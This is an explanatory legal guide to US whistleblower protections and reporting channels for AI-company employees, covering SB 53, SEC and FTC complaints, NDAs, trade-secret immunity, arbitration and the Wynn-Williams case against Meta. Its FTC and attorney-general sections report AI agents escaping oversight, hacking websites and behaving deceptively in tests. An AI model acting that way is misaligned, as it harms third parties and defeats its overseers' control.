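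In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of a much broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a ban on retaliation against employees and independent contractors, with remedies much like those in S. 1792. But the ban covers only reports of violations of federal AI law. It doesn't mention dangers that break no law, though Obernolte also backed the House companion to S. 1792, which would protect warnings about such dangers.

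The draft would also override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, for three years after enactment. This could leave some Californians with less protection than they have now. The draft would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, so an employee who reported a breach of that duty would have federal protection. But if a court decided that the override extended to SB 53's whistleblower provisions, a safety researcher who warned of a catastrophic risk that involved no violation of law might have no protection. Section 1102.5 should survive, because the draft spares laws of general application, but it would not help that researcher.

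The draft's sponsors released it to collect comments before formally introducing a bill. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get through committee or the House because some companies and members of Congress opposed it.

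## Reporting wrongdoing to regulators and Congress

No federal agency is responsible for receiving warnings about AI in general. A person who wants the government to act has to work out which laws the company may have broken and which agencies enforce them. Anyone may send these agencies a complaint, including former employees, contractors and outside critics.

### What a complaint can and cannot do

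A complaint can prompt an investigation, and investigators can demand documents that the person complaining could not have obtained. If the company later fires the employee, the agency's dated receipt helps prove that the report came first. Sometimes legal protection depends on making the complaint. Under Dodd-Frank, for example, an employee can bring a retaliation claim only if they reported to the SEC in writing.

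A complaint doesn't give anyone their job back or pause a lawsuit that the company has filed against them. The agency doesn't have to act on it either. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should normally leave alone an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in the year to September 2025, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), and the agency closed 1,095 investigations without enforcement action. Agencies rarely discuss open investigations, so someone who files a complaint may wait years without learning whether anybody took it seriously.

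Lying to a federal agency is a crime, though making an honest mistake is not. A careful employee still separates what they saw from what they infer when writing a report.

### When AI safety is a matter for the SEC

The SEC can act when someone deceives investors about something material, meaning something a reasonable investor would probably consider important. It has no power over dangerous models as such. Suppose a developer's prospectus states that the company tests every model before release to see whether it could help someone make biological weapons. If staff skipped the test for the company's best-selling model, the statement is false. Investors might well care, since the company could face lawsuits or have to withdraw the product.

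A company may also mislead investors by warning that a model "could" escape its test environment when one already has. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors pursue a similar claim against Alphabet. The company had repeated general warnings about security without mentioning a privacy flaw that Google had already found in its Google+ network.

The SEC has brought cases over false claims about AI, but the best-known ones concerned whether a company used the technology at all. In 2025, for example, it sued Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers did them by hand. Nate was a private company, so the case is relevant to staff at AI developers that haven't listed their shares. A case over a skipped safety test would probably be harder to pursue, because the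 SEC would have to show that investors cared about the test.

### SEC tips and rewards

A person reports through the SEC's website or on a paper form, Form TCR ("tip, complaint or referral"). On the form, they describe what happened, who was involved, how they know and what evidence exists. Anyone who wants a reward must also declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true to the best of their knowledge. Congress set up the programme to encourage "specific, timely and credible" information, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. A good tip about the skipped test would quote the sentence in the prospectus, give the model's release date and identify the system where the results should be.

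A person can report anonymously and still qualify for a reward, but only through a lawyer. The client signs the form and gives it to the lawyer, who submits the tip without the client's name. The SEC must learn the client's name before it pays the reward.

The reward is 10–30% of the money collected if the SEC obtains more than $1 million in sanctions. If $20 million is collected, the reward would be $2–6 million, which several whistleblowers may have to share. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes a whistleblower who saved investigators much time but received no payment with the final order because the agency had collected no money.

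Under the rules, the SEC presumes that a whistleblower should get the full 30% if the maximum award would be $5 million or less. The whistleblower can lose that presumption by waiting unreasonably long to report, taking part in the misconduct or giving investigators little help. In fiscal 2025, the SEC reduced eight awards for delay and four for the whistleblower's involvement in the misconduct. Reporting inside the company first is optional and can increase the percentage, but a whistleblower who does so faces a 120-day limit for then reporting to the SEC.

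Few people who send tips to the SEC receive an award. In fiscal 2025 the agency received about 27,000 whistleblower tips, about 12,000 of them from two people. It awarded just over $60 million to 48 people and denied awards to 275. Excluding those two people's tips, that is about one award for every 300 tips. The ratio is only a rough guide, because most awards relate to tips from earlier years.

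The next year was better. The SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the year to September 2026, according to Smoak (2026) in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. The average was about $2.4 million, but a typical award was probably much smaller. Whistleblower Network News calculated that three people had received nearly 90% of the first $88 million awarded that year.

Tips about AI also compete with other work for the SEC's attention. The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions in the same year, 113 of which followed from earlier convictions or court orders. Its priorities include insider trading, frauds on small investors, and false company disclosures, which could cover a false safety claim.

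### The Federal Trade Commission and its 2026 inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. A company may break this rule if it promises not to train models on customers' conversations and then trains on them, or if it advertises a chatbot as tested for children when nobody tested it. The FTC doesn't need to show that the company misled investors.

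Anyone can complain through the FTC's website, but the agency doesn't resolve individual disputes or pay rewards for tips. No general federal statute gives workers a retaliation claim for reporting to the FTC, so they must rely on other laws, such as California's Section 1102.5. Bloomberg Government notes that general whistleblower laws in some other states may also cover reports of deceptive practices.

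On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency uses such demands to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit, and they are not findings of wrongdoing. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

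On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received such demands but didn't name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

No whistleblower is publicly known to have prompted the inquiry. Curi links it to incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, and mentions no whistleblower. There may still be one, because an agency would normally keep a whistleblower's identity secret.

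An employee who receives a personal demand for testimony has a particular reason to see a lawyer quickly. The SEC does not pay awards for information that a person submits only after the SEC or certain other authorities, including other federal agencies, have asked them about the same subject. An engineer who answers the FTC's questions in November and reports the same facts to the SEC in December may therefore get no award, even if the report leads to a large penalty.

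According to Curi, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair helps lead, announced in October that AI companies must report incidents immediately. That requirement may not be in any statute or regulation, so an employee who reports that a company hid an incident should also identify a law the company may have broken, such as SB 53 or the ban on deceptive practices.

### State attorneys general

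State attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer laws without the FTC's permission. On the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of them sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

California's Attorney General has also sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, but "ignored or missed" signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. An insider could be valuable in a case like this, because a dated internal warning might show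 that managers knew about the escapes and carried on, which is worse than failing to notice them.

The same office enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. It accepts complaints from outsiders as well as employees. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. A critic can make such a complaint without inside information by comparing a company's published safety framework with what the company published about a new model.

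OpenAI also answers to two attorneys general because a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business. California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, both supervise the charity. In October 2025 both attorneys general allowed OpenAI to restructure, with conditions. On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model.

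An employee who knows that managers hid a test result from that committee has a good reason to tell both offices. It's less clear that Section 1102.5 would protect the report, because breaking a promise to an attorney general is not the same as breaking a statute. The employee would be safer if they could also explain how the conduct broke charity or consumer law. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose, so charity supervisors have no similar role there.

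### Export controls, sanctions and the Justice Department

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces limits on exporting advanced AI chips and takes tips from the public. Beri and Baker suggest that a whistleblower programme could alert the bureau to more cases of chip smuggling into China. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, proposed rewards for such tips. Export rules change often, so an employee should check the current ones before reporting a shipment or a transfer of model weights as unlawful.

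Sanctions are separate rules that ban dealings with particular countries, companies and people. The Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network runs a reward programme for reports of sanctions violations and money laundering, with awards of 10–30% when penalties exceed $1 million. The statute behind it also forbids retaliation, and a worker has 90 days to complain to OSHA. An employee could use this programme to report a company for selling model access to a sanctioned firm, but generally not for shipping a restricted chip to a buyer that isn't under sanctions, because that would breach only export law.

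The False Claims Act, the Justice Department's oldest reward scheme, lets a private person sue a company that has cheated the federal government. The company may have to pay three times the government's loss. The person who sues normally gets 15–25% of the money recovered if the government joins the case, and 25–30% if it doesn't. An AI developer could face such a suit if it falsely told the Defense Department that it had run a security test that mattered to the decision to pay.

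The lawsuit stays secret while the Justice Department investigates, but the name of the person who filed it usually becomes public later. The act also protects workers from retaliation, and they have three years to sue for double back pay. A federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that these private suits are unconstitutional, so anyone considering one may want to ask a lawyer where that dispute stands.

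In August 2024 the Justice Department also began a three-year pilot programme that pays for tips about certain corporate crimes. In 2025 it added sanctions offences and fraud on federal programmes. Awards come from property the company forfeits and can reach 30% of the first $100 million. The department can choose to pay nothing, and it excludes people who could claim under another reward programme. The pilot itself gives workers no retaliation claim.

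### Disclosures to Congress

A congressional committee that receives a tip can demand documents, question executives under oath and press an agency to investigate, but Congress can't reinstate a worker or fine a company over it. Congress may be the most useful place to report a danger that no current law forbids, because it can change the law.

Members of Congress can publicize a complaint without naming the person who made it. In July 2024, a letter on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" OpenAI whistleblowers urged the SEC to enforce its rule against agreements that discourage people from contacting the agency. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave a copy to the Associated Press. But a congressional office could also reveal something a whistleblower wanted to keep private, and no general law requires it to keep a private-sector employee's name secret. An employee should therefore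 agree on terms with the staff before sending documents or signing anything.

### Which recipients carry legal protection

Sarbanes-Oxley, the two contractor statutes and New York's Section 740 expressly protect reports to Congress, but only on the subjects those statutes cover. California's Section 1102.5 covers reports to government agencies, including the SEC, the FTC, the Commerce Department and the attorneys general. It is less clear whether the section covers a private letter to a senator, because it doesn't mention individual legislators. A Californian who wants to write to Congress would be wise to send the same report to an agency first. To be protected, a warning about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law has to go to one of the few recipients listed in SB 53.

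Protection also depends on where the employee works. Texas has no general whistleblower statute for private-sector workers, and the main exception its courts have made to at-will employment covers employees fired solely for refusing to commit a crime. If a company fires two engineers for reporting the same deceptive safety claim to the FTC, the one in San Francisco could have a retaliation claim while the one in Austin might have none.

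### How anonymity fails

Only 13% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's 30 cases reported anonymously. Anonymous reporting is probably more common than that, because people who stay anonymous seldom become well known enough to be included in such a sample. Leaving a name off a report often isn't enough to hide who sent it.

The facts in a tip may identify its sender. If four people attended the meeting it describes, the company can narrow the search to those four, and it may already know which of them objected. An employee can reduce this risk by leaving out details that only a few people knew, but those details often make the tip credible.

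Documents can also identify the person who shared them. In 2017 federal investigators examining the leak of a classified report to a news outlet found that six people had printed it. One of them, the contractor Reality Winner, had emailed the outlet from her work computer. Whistleblower law didn't protect her leak, but a company can use the same method to identify someone whose report is lawful. AI companies keep detailed records of who opens files and runs models. A screenshot may show a username, and a company can give each reader a slightly different version of a document to find out who leaks it. An employee who tells an agency where to find a record, without copying it, leaves less evidence and gives the company less reason to complain about stolen files.

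The SEC must generally keep a whistleblower's identity confidential but may have to reveal it in a court case. Investigators may also make the source obvious without naming anyone, by asking the company for one obscure log. A whistleblower who sues for retaliation has to give up anonymity to prove the claim.

### A safety test that may never have happened

Suppose a large AI developer in San Francisco states in a public report on its new model that outside biologists spent two weeks before the release trying to get the model to help with weapons. An engineer who runs the company's test systems can find no record of this and believes it never happened. She could be wrong, since the biologists might have used another firm's computers. But she asked the two colleagues who would normally have arranged access, and neither had heard of the test.

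Several agencies could act, depending on who received the claim and what they did because of it.

| Who could act | Legal ground | What they would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| California Attorney General | SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk; state consumer law | The claim was false or misleading in a way that mattered |
| FTC | Ban on deceptive practices | The claim was likely to mislead customers and affect their choices |
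| SEC | Securities fraud | The company misled investors about something important to them |
| Justice Department | False Claims Act | The company knowingly made the claim to a government customer, and it mattered to payment |

California's Attorney General is the natural first choice, because SB 53 deals directly with false statements about catastrophic risk. The office wouldn't have to find a customer or investor who relied on the claim. Section 1102.5 would protect the engineer's report to any of the four if she had reasonable cause to believe the company had broken a law that applied to the claim. If the company repeated the claim in its prospectus, she should also write to the SEC before any retaliation occurs, so that she can use Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation.

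Her report should quote the published sentence, list the systems she searched and the dates she covered, and admit that the test could have happened elsewhere. The Attorney General could then ask the company for the biologists' contract and their results. If the company produces them, the matter may end there, but she would still be protected if her belief was reasonable when she made the report.

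She should not count on staying anonymous, because her searches of the test systems have probably left a record and her two colleagues know that she asked. If the company is likely to identify her anyway, she may be better off also sending her manager a dated email about the missing test. Section 1102.5 protects that report too, and the email would make it hard for the company to claim later that it didn't know about her concern.

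## Confidentiality, non-disparagement and arbitration agreements

The San Francisco engineer who doubts that the biologists' test took place almost certainly signed a confidentiality agreement when she joined the company. Read literally, it might forbid her to tell the Attorney General anything about the test systems. A court would probably refuse to enforce it that way, but she could face serious consequences under the agreement if she gave the same facts to a newspaper.

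### What the agreements forbid

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), bars a person from revealing certain information, usually even after they leave the company. A non-disparagement clause bars criticism, even criticism that uses only public facts. A true statement can still breach the clause, although truth is a defense to defamation. Companies often put these clauses in severance agreements, in which a departing employee accepts money and gives up legal claims. An arbitration agreement moves disputes from court to a private arbitrator, who may then decide what the employee is allowed to say.

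Courts normally enforce such terms, but they can refuse when enforcement would harm the public more than it would protect the company's legitimate interests. For example, a judge might enforce a confidentiality agreement against an engineer who takes model weights to a competitor but refuse to enforce the same wording against one who reports fraud to the police, because the company has no legitimate interest in hiding evidence of fraud. The rest of the agreement usually remains in force, so the engineer who reported the fraud still can't talk freely about other company secrets.

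### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo worked for two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams and resigned in April 2024. According to AIWI, OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing staff from criticising the company, doing anything that might damage its finances or reputation, or revealing that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign or later broke the terms risked losing vested equity. OpenAI had used such agreements since 2017, but few outsiders knew, because those who signed couldn't mention them.

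Kokotajlo refused to sign because he wanted to keep his ability to criticise OpenAI, though he wasn't yet sure what he would say. On 11 May he wrote on the web forum LessWrong that the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7–2 million. His refusal left him free to criticise the company but not to publish its secrets, because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

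On 17 May the news site Vox published an investigation by Kelsey Piper, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then told former staff in a memo that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and to release former employees from existing ones, except where the company had promised not to disparage them in return. Altman said he hadn't known about the equity terms. Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them.

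If the memo was accurate, OpenAI never took equity from anyone under these terms. It may not have needed to, since almost everyone seems to have signed. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, and counts five who have publicly confirmed their release.

OpenAI made these changes voluntarily, and no court ruled on whether the agreements were lawful, so another company could try similar terms. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. One of its co-founders wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them and would not enforce the old ones.

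That same month, the OpenAI whistleblowers who complained to the SEC alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any government reward. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements, and Senator Grassley sent his own letter in August. His office later argued that AI companies' alleged use of such terms discourages disclosures to the federal government, including Congress. The SEC has announced no action on the complaint. OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns now states that employees may report to government agencies such as the SEC.

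### SEC Rule 21F-17

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. It forbids anyone to "impede" a person from communicating directly with the agency's staff about a possible securities violation. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement against such a communication breaks the rule.

The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, $225,000 over its severance agreements. The agreements expressly allowed former employees to report to the government but made them give up any whistleblower reward. The SEC treated this waiver as an obstacle to reporting, although it knew of nobody the waiver had stopped. An OpenAI employee's complaint about similar wording could therefore succeed even if the wording had not stopped anyone from reporting.

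The rule covers only communications with the SEC about securities law, so it wouldn't help an engineer who wants to tell the Commerce Department about smuggled chips. Employees generally can't sue under the rule, but they can send the SEC a copy of the offending contract and use the rule to argue that the clause is unenforceable. They may not get a reward for reporting the contract, since a fine the size of Monolith's is too small to qualify.

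### California and federal limits on silencing employees

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop covered employees from reporting a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53 to the recipients the statute lists. It also bans contracts that stop them from making reports protected by Section 1102.5.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told the Senate in 2024 that departing staff would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement. The San Francisco Public Press rightly objects that SB 53 doesn't mention this kind of loss. But a contract that cancelled a safety researcher's shares for writing to the Attorney General would probably still be unlawful, because its purpose would be to prevent the report. SB 53 would not stop a company from cancelling shares over a critical newspaper article. It's also unclear how far SB 53's ban helps people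 who have already left, because the statute defines a covered employee as "an employee" with certain duties.

Another California law, the Silenced No More Act, gives departing staff more freedom over whom they tell. Since 2022 it has barred employers from using separation agreements to stop people disclosing "information about unlawful acts in the workplace". It was aimed mainly at harassment and discrimination but also covers other conduct the employee reasonably believes is unlawful. The act doesn't limit who may hear the information, so a former employee can tell a journalist. The company can still keep the size of the payment and its trade secrets confidential. A false public statement about a model's safety might count as an unlawful act in the workplace, but a company would probably argue that the phrase covers only how it treats its staff.

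The federal Speak Out Act of 2022 is narrower. It stops courts from enforcing confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses in disputes over sexual harassment or assault, and only if the person agreed to the clause before the dispute arose. It therefore doesn't protect an employee who complains of harassment and then signs a severance agreement containing such a clause.

### Severance terms

A company can attach conditions to severance pay because it usually doesn't have to offer any, but it can't attach the same conditions to money it already owes. California employers must pay final wages and reimburse necessary work expenses whether or not the employee signs anything. When a California employer offers a separation agreement that releases employment claims, it must normally tell the employee about the right to consult a lawyer and allow at least five business days to do so. The employee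 can use that time to ask for an exception for reports to any government body.

The National Labor Relations Board set a stricter limit in *McLaren Macomb* (2023). A Michigan hospital had offered 11 workers it was laying off severance agreements that barred them from disparaging the hospital or disclosing the agreement. The Board held that merely offering such broad terms was unlawful, because they could deter workers from discussing their working conditions or helping the Board. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing all of the Board's reasoning.

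In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew a memo that had told regional offices to apply *McLaren Macomb* broadly. That changed which cases the Board's lawyers were likely to pursue, but only the Board or a higher court can overturn the decision. By custom, the Board overturns precedent only with three votes, which is hard because it has struggled to keep three members. A worker offered severance should still check whether *McLaren Macomb* stands. Like the rest of federal labour law, the decision doesn't help supervisors or managers.

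### Trade-secret immunity

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Test results, training methods and model weights can all qualify. Since 2016, Section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the US Code has protected people from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law if their disclosure meets these conditions:

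1. They disclose the secret to a federal, state or local government official, or to a lawyer.
2. They do so in confidence.
3. Their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

The engineer with the missing test would meet all three conditions if she sent her findings privately to California's Attorney General because she suspected a breach of SB 53. She wouldn't have to prove the breach. The immunity would not cover a copy she sent to a friend at a rival laboratory.

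A person can also include a trade secret in a court filing if the filing is sealed from the public. A worker who sues for retaliation after reporting a suspected violation may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, as long as any filing that contains it is sealed. The section protects contractors and consultants as well as employees. Companies are supposed to mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. A company that doesn't can still sue, but it can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the federal trade-secret statute from an employee who never received the notice.

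Even for a report to an official, the immunity covers only liability under trade-secret law. A company may still sue for breach of contract, and the employee then has to rely on public policy or on a statute such as Section 1102.5. The immunity also doesn't protect an employee who breaks into a system to get the information.

The biggest gaps concern warnings to the public and dangers that break no law.

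| Recipient | Suspected breach of law | Danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Government official, in confidence | Trade-secret immunity; a contract usually can't forbid the report | No immunity; SB 53 overrides a contract if a covered employee reports a catastrophic risk to a listed authority |
| Lawyer, in confidence | Immunity if the purpose is to report or investigate the breach | No express immunity, though the lawyer must keep the secret |
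| Journalist or the public | No immunity; California protects disclosures about unlawful acts in the workplace | No immunity; the contract normally applies |

SB 53 protects some reports that the federal trade-secret immunity doesn't cover. Suppose a safety researcher tells the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk at a company that has broken no law. SB 53 stops the company from using a contract to forbid the report, but the federal immunity doesn't apply because the researcher suspects no violation. The company would look bad if it brought a trade-secret claim, and a court might treat the claim as unlawful retaliation, but the statutes don't settle whether it is. The researcher can reduce the legal risk by describing the danger and the test results without including code or detailed methods.

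### Documents a worker copies

An employee's right to report something doesn't automatically include a right to take documents. Judges look at how the employee got the documents, who they gave them to, and whether they needed them to make the report. An employee who keeps a few emails they received in their normal work, and shows them only to a lawyer or regulator, is in a much better position than one who searches a colleague's folders.

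A whistleblower who copies documents in bulk can be held liable for breaching a confidentiality agreement. Mary Cafasso suspected her employer, a General Dynamics subsidiary, of cheating the government. She copied almost 11 gigabytes of data before leaving, then sued under the False Claims Act. The company counterclaimed for breach of her confidentiality agreement and won. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit saw some merit in an exception for whistleblowers, but said they would have to show that taking the documents was reasonably necessary, which Cafasso could not do because she had taken far too much.

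An employee who gives company documents to a lawyer can still be sued. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurance company Unum, took boxes of papers from its offices and handed them to his lawyer. Unum sued, and in 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the trade-secret claim. The judge said it wasn't yet clear what the papers contained or whether Loftus would use them to report anything. Section 1833(b) might still have protected him later in the case.

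Copying can also reduce what a worker recovers from a successful claim. In *McKennon v. Nashville Banner* (1995), an age-discrimination case, the employer learned during the lawsuit that the employee had copied confidential papers before her dismissal. The US Supreme Court let her claim continue, but held that if an employer proves it would have dismissed a worker for such misconduct alone, the worker normally can't get reinstatement or front pay, and back pay stops on the day the employer found out. An AI company employee who copies a whole shared drive to prove a strong case could therefore lose most of the case's value.

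A worker who fears the company will delete evidence can ask a lawyer to send a letter demanding that the company preserve it. Messages between the company and its lawyers need particular care, because a judge may order their return and bar the worker's lawyer from the case for having read them.

### Arbitration and the claims exempt from it

In California, an employer that requires arbitration as a condition of employment pays most of the cost, and the arbitrator can award whatever a court could. But there is no jury, the public can't attend, and courts almost never overturn an award because the arbitrator misread the law.

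The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires courts to enforce most arbitration agreements, and it overrides state laws that single them out for worse treatment. California passed a law to stop employers from making arbitration a condition of a job, but a federal appeals court blocked it in 2023. A claim under Section 1102.5 therefore goes to arbitration if the contract requires it, and a claim under SB 53 probably does too. Disputes about equity also often go to arbitration. A California court can still issue a temporary order if the arbitration award might otherwise come too late to help, which could matter to someone whose shares are about to vest.

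Sarbanes-Oxley retaliation claims can go to court despite an arbitration agreement, as Broad-Cavanagh notes in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections*. Claims under the two federal contractor statutes can too. Since March 2022, a person alleging sexual harassment or assault has also been able to choose court. A government agency that never signed the agreement can investigate and sue in its own name.

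The harassment exemption can also allow related claims to go to court, but only if the employee adequately alleges harassment. In 2025, a federal judge in Manhattan sent a former Meta employee's retaliation claim to arbitration because the employee hadn't adequately alleged sexual harassment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Manager Must Arbitrate Reprisal Claim Over Sex Bias Reports* (2025).

### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

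Companies can also use arbitration to stop someone speaking. Facebook, now called Meta, dismissed Sarah Wynn-Williams, its director of global public policy, in August 2017. Two weeks later she signed a severance agreement that forbade "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its staff or her departure, and sent disputes to arbitration. The agreement's text and most of what follows come from the lawsuit she later brought, *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026). *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) dates the clause to her first days at the company, but the complaint quotes it from the severance agreement. The difference matters because Meta says she accepted $780,000 in return for signing that agreement, as Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports.

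Wynn-Williams filed a 78-page report with the SEC in April 2024. She then wrote *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses executives of sexual harassment and of courting the Chinese government. On 7 March 2025, four days before publication, Meta began arbitration and asked for an emergency ruling. An emergency arbitrator can make temporary orders before anyone has heard the full case.

Nicholas Gowen, the emergency arbitrator, held a hearing that Wynn-Williams did not attend. She alleges that Meta sent notice to a defunct email address although it had a working one. Gowen found that Meta had shown a "likelihood of success" on its contract claim, according to KQED, and would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He had no power over the publisher, which hadn't signed the severance agreement, so the book came out and became a bestseller.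 But he ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting it and to make no critical comments about Meta, even if she believed them to be true.

A court would have been much less likely to grant that order so quickly. American judges very rarely forbid speech before deciding whether it is unlawful, and Meta would have had to argue its case in public. Meta's spokesman called the book "false and defamatory", but according to the complaint the company has never sued her for defamation, where the central issue would have been whether the book was true.

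Gowen refused to lift the order on 31 March. By her account, he suggested that she couldn't even talk informally with legislators, because they might repeat the book's claims. Nine days later she testified to a Senate subcommittee anyway. *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower*, from Senator Hawley's office, describes "extraordinary pressure from Meta to silence her" before that hearing.

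Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement, so 16 breaches would cost Wynn-Williams more than the payout she received. In March 2026 it also asked for $1,500 for each breach of the emergency order. She says she had spoken at events about AI and digital warfare but never about Meta or the book, and that Meta sent people to watch her. A second arbitrator, who is hearing the full case, told her she had probably broken the order if she appeared at an event knowing her presence was likely to encourage sales of the book. In May she sat silently through a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales, and Meta then asked for further penalties over her appearance.

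She sued Meta in a federal court in California on 25 June 2026. She argues that the order violates her right to free speech, that she signed the agreement under duress, and that the 2022 law on sexual harassment disputes lets her avoid arbitration. She also relies on Meta's public statements. In 2018 the company announced that it would stop forcing harassment claims into arbitration, and in 2022 it told shareholders that its employment agreements did not stop staff from discussing workplace conduct.

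Meta replies that Wynn-Williams broke her agreement and wrote a book full of inaccuracies, according to Fortune (2026). The company told the court in August that she had agreed to arbitrate when she took the money.

Her arguments vary in strength. She alleges that Meta required her to sign before it would reimburse more than $300,000 she had spent on executives' travel and other business costs. If so, Meta was withholding money it may already have owed her, which supports the duress claim. But courts are usually sceptical of people who keep a payment for years before challenging the agreement under which they received it. The harassment law applies only to disputes or claims that arose after it took effect in March 2022, and she left Facebook in 2017. Her lawyers can point out that Meta started the arbitration in 2025, but Meta can answer that its claim concerns a book, not harassment. Meta's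 2022 statement referred to employment agreements, which a court may not read as including a severance agreement.

She also argues that the severance terms were an unfair labour practice. She repeatedly stresses in her complaint that she couldn't hire staff or approve budgets on her own judgment, probably to show that she wasn't a supervisor or manager.

A less noticed passage in the agreement may also be a problem for Meta. It bars her from recovering "any monetary benefit" from a claim that a government agency brings on her behalf. If that includes SEC rewards, the passage resembles the clause for which Monolith paid a penalty. The resemblance might help her with the SEC, but it wouldn't necessarily cancel the ban on criticising Meta.

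The arbitrator scheduled the full hearing for October 2026. The emergency order was still in force when Sarah Wynn-Williams gave the Orwell Lecture in London on 26 November, according to Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole*. By then it had lasted more than 20 months. She told the audience that she couldn't discuss her own case and called for AI insiders to be free to speak despite their NDAs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026).

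## Lawsuits, demand letters and subpoenas against critics

Meta could take Sarah Wynn-Williams to arbitration because she had signed an agreement with it. Outside critics usually haven't signed one, so a company that wants to use the law against them has to send a demand letter, file a lawsuit or issue a subpoena. Anyone who receives one of these should quickly work out which it is, because the deadline may be only two weeks away.

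### Letters, lawsuits and subpoenas

| | Demand letter | Lawsuit | Subpoena for documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | A company or its lawyer | A company, through a court | Usually a lawyer in an existing case |
| Time to respond | No legal deadline | Usually 21 days in federal court and 30 in California's courts | In federal cases, 14 days to object, or less if the documents are due sooner |
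| If the recipient does nothing | The company may sue | The company can win by default | The recipient may lose the right to object, and a judge can impose penalties for contempt |

A demand letter involves no court, and the company sets any deadline in it. But if the letter identifies a real mistake, correcting it early makes a lawsuit less likely. The recipient should keep any relevant messages, because courts can punish people who destroy evidence after they have reason to expect a lawsuit. A few letters contain threats that amount to extortion, which is a crime.

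A lawsuit is more dangerous to ignore than a demand letter or a subpoena. If the critic doesn't respond, the court can accept the company's allegations and award damages, even if the company has very little evidence.

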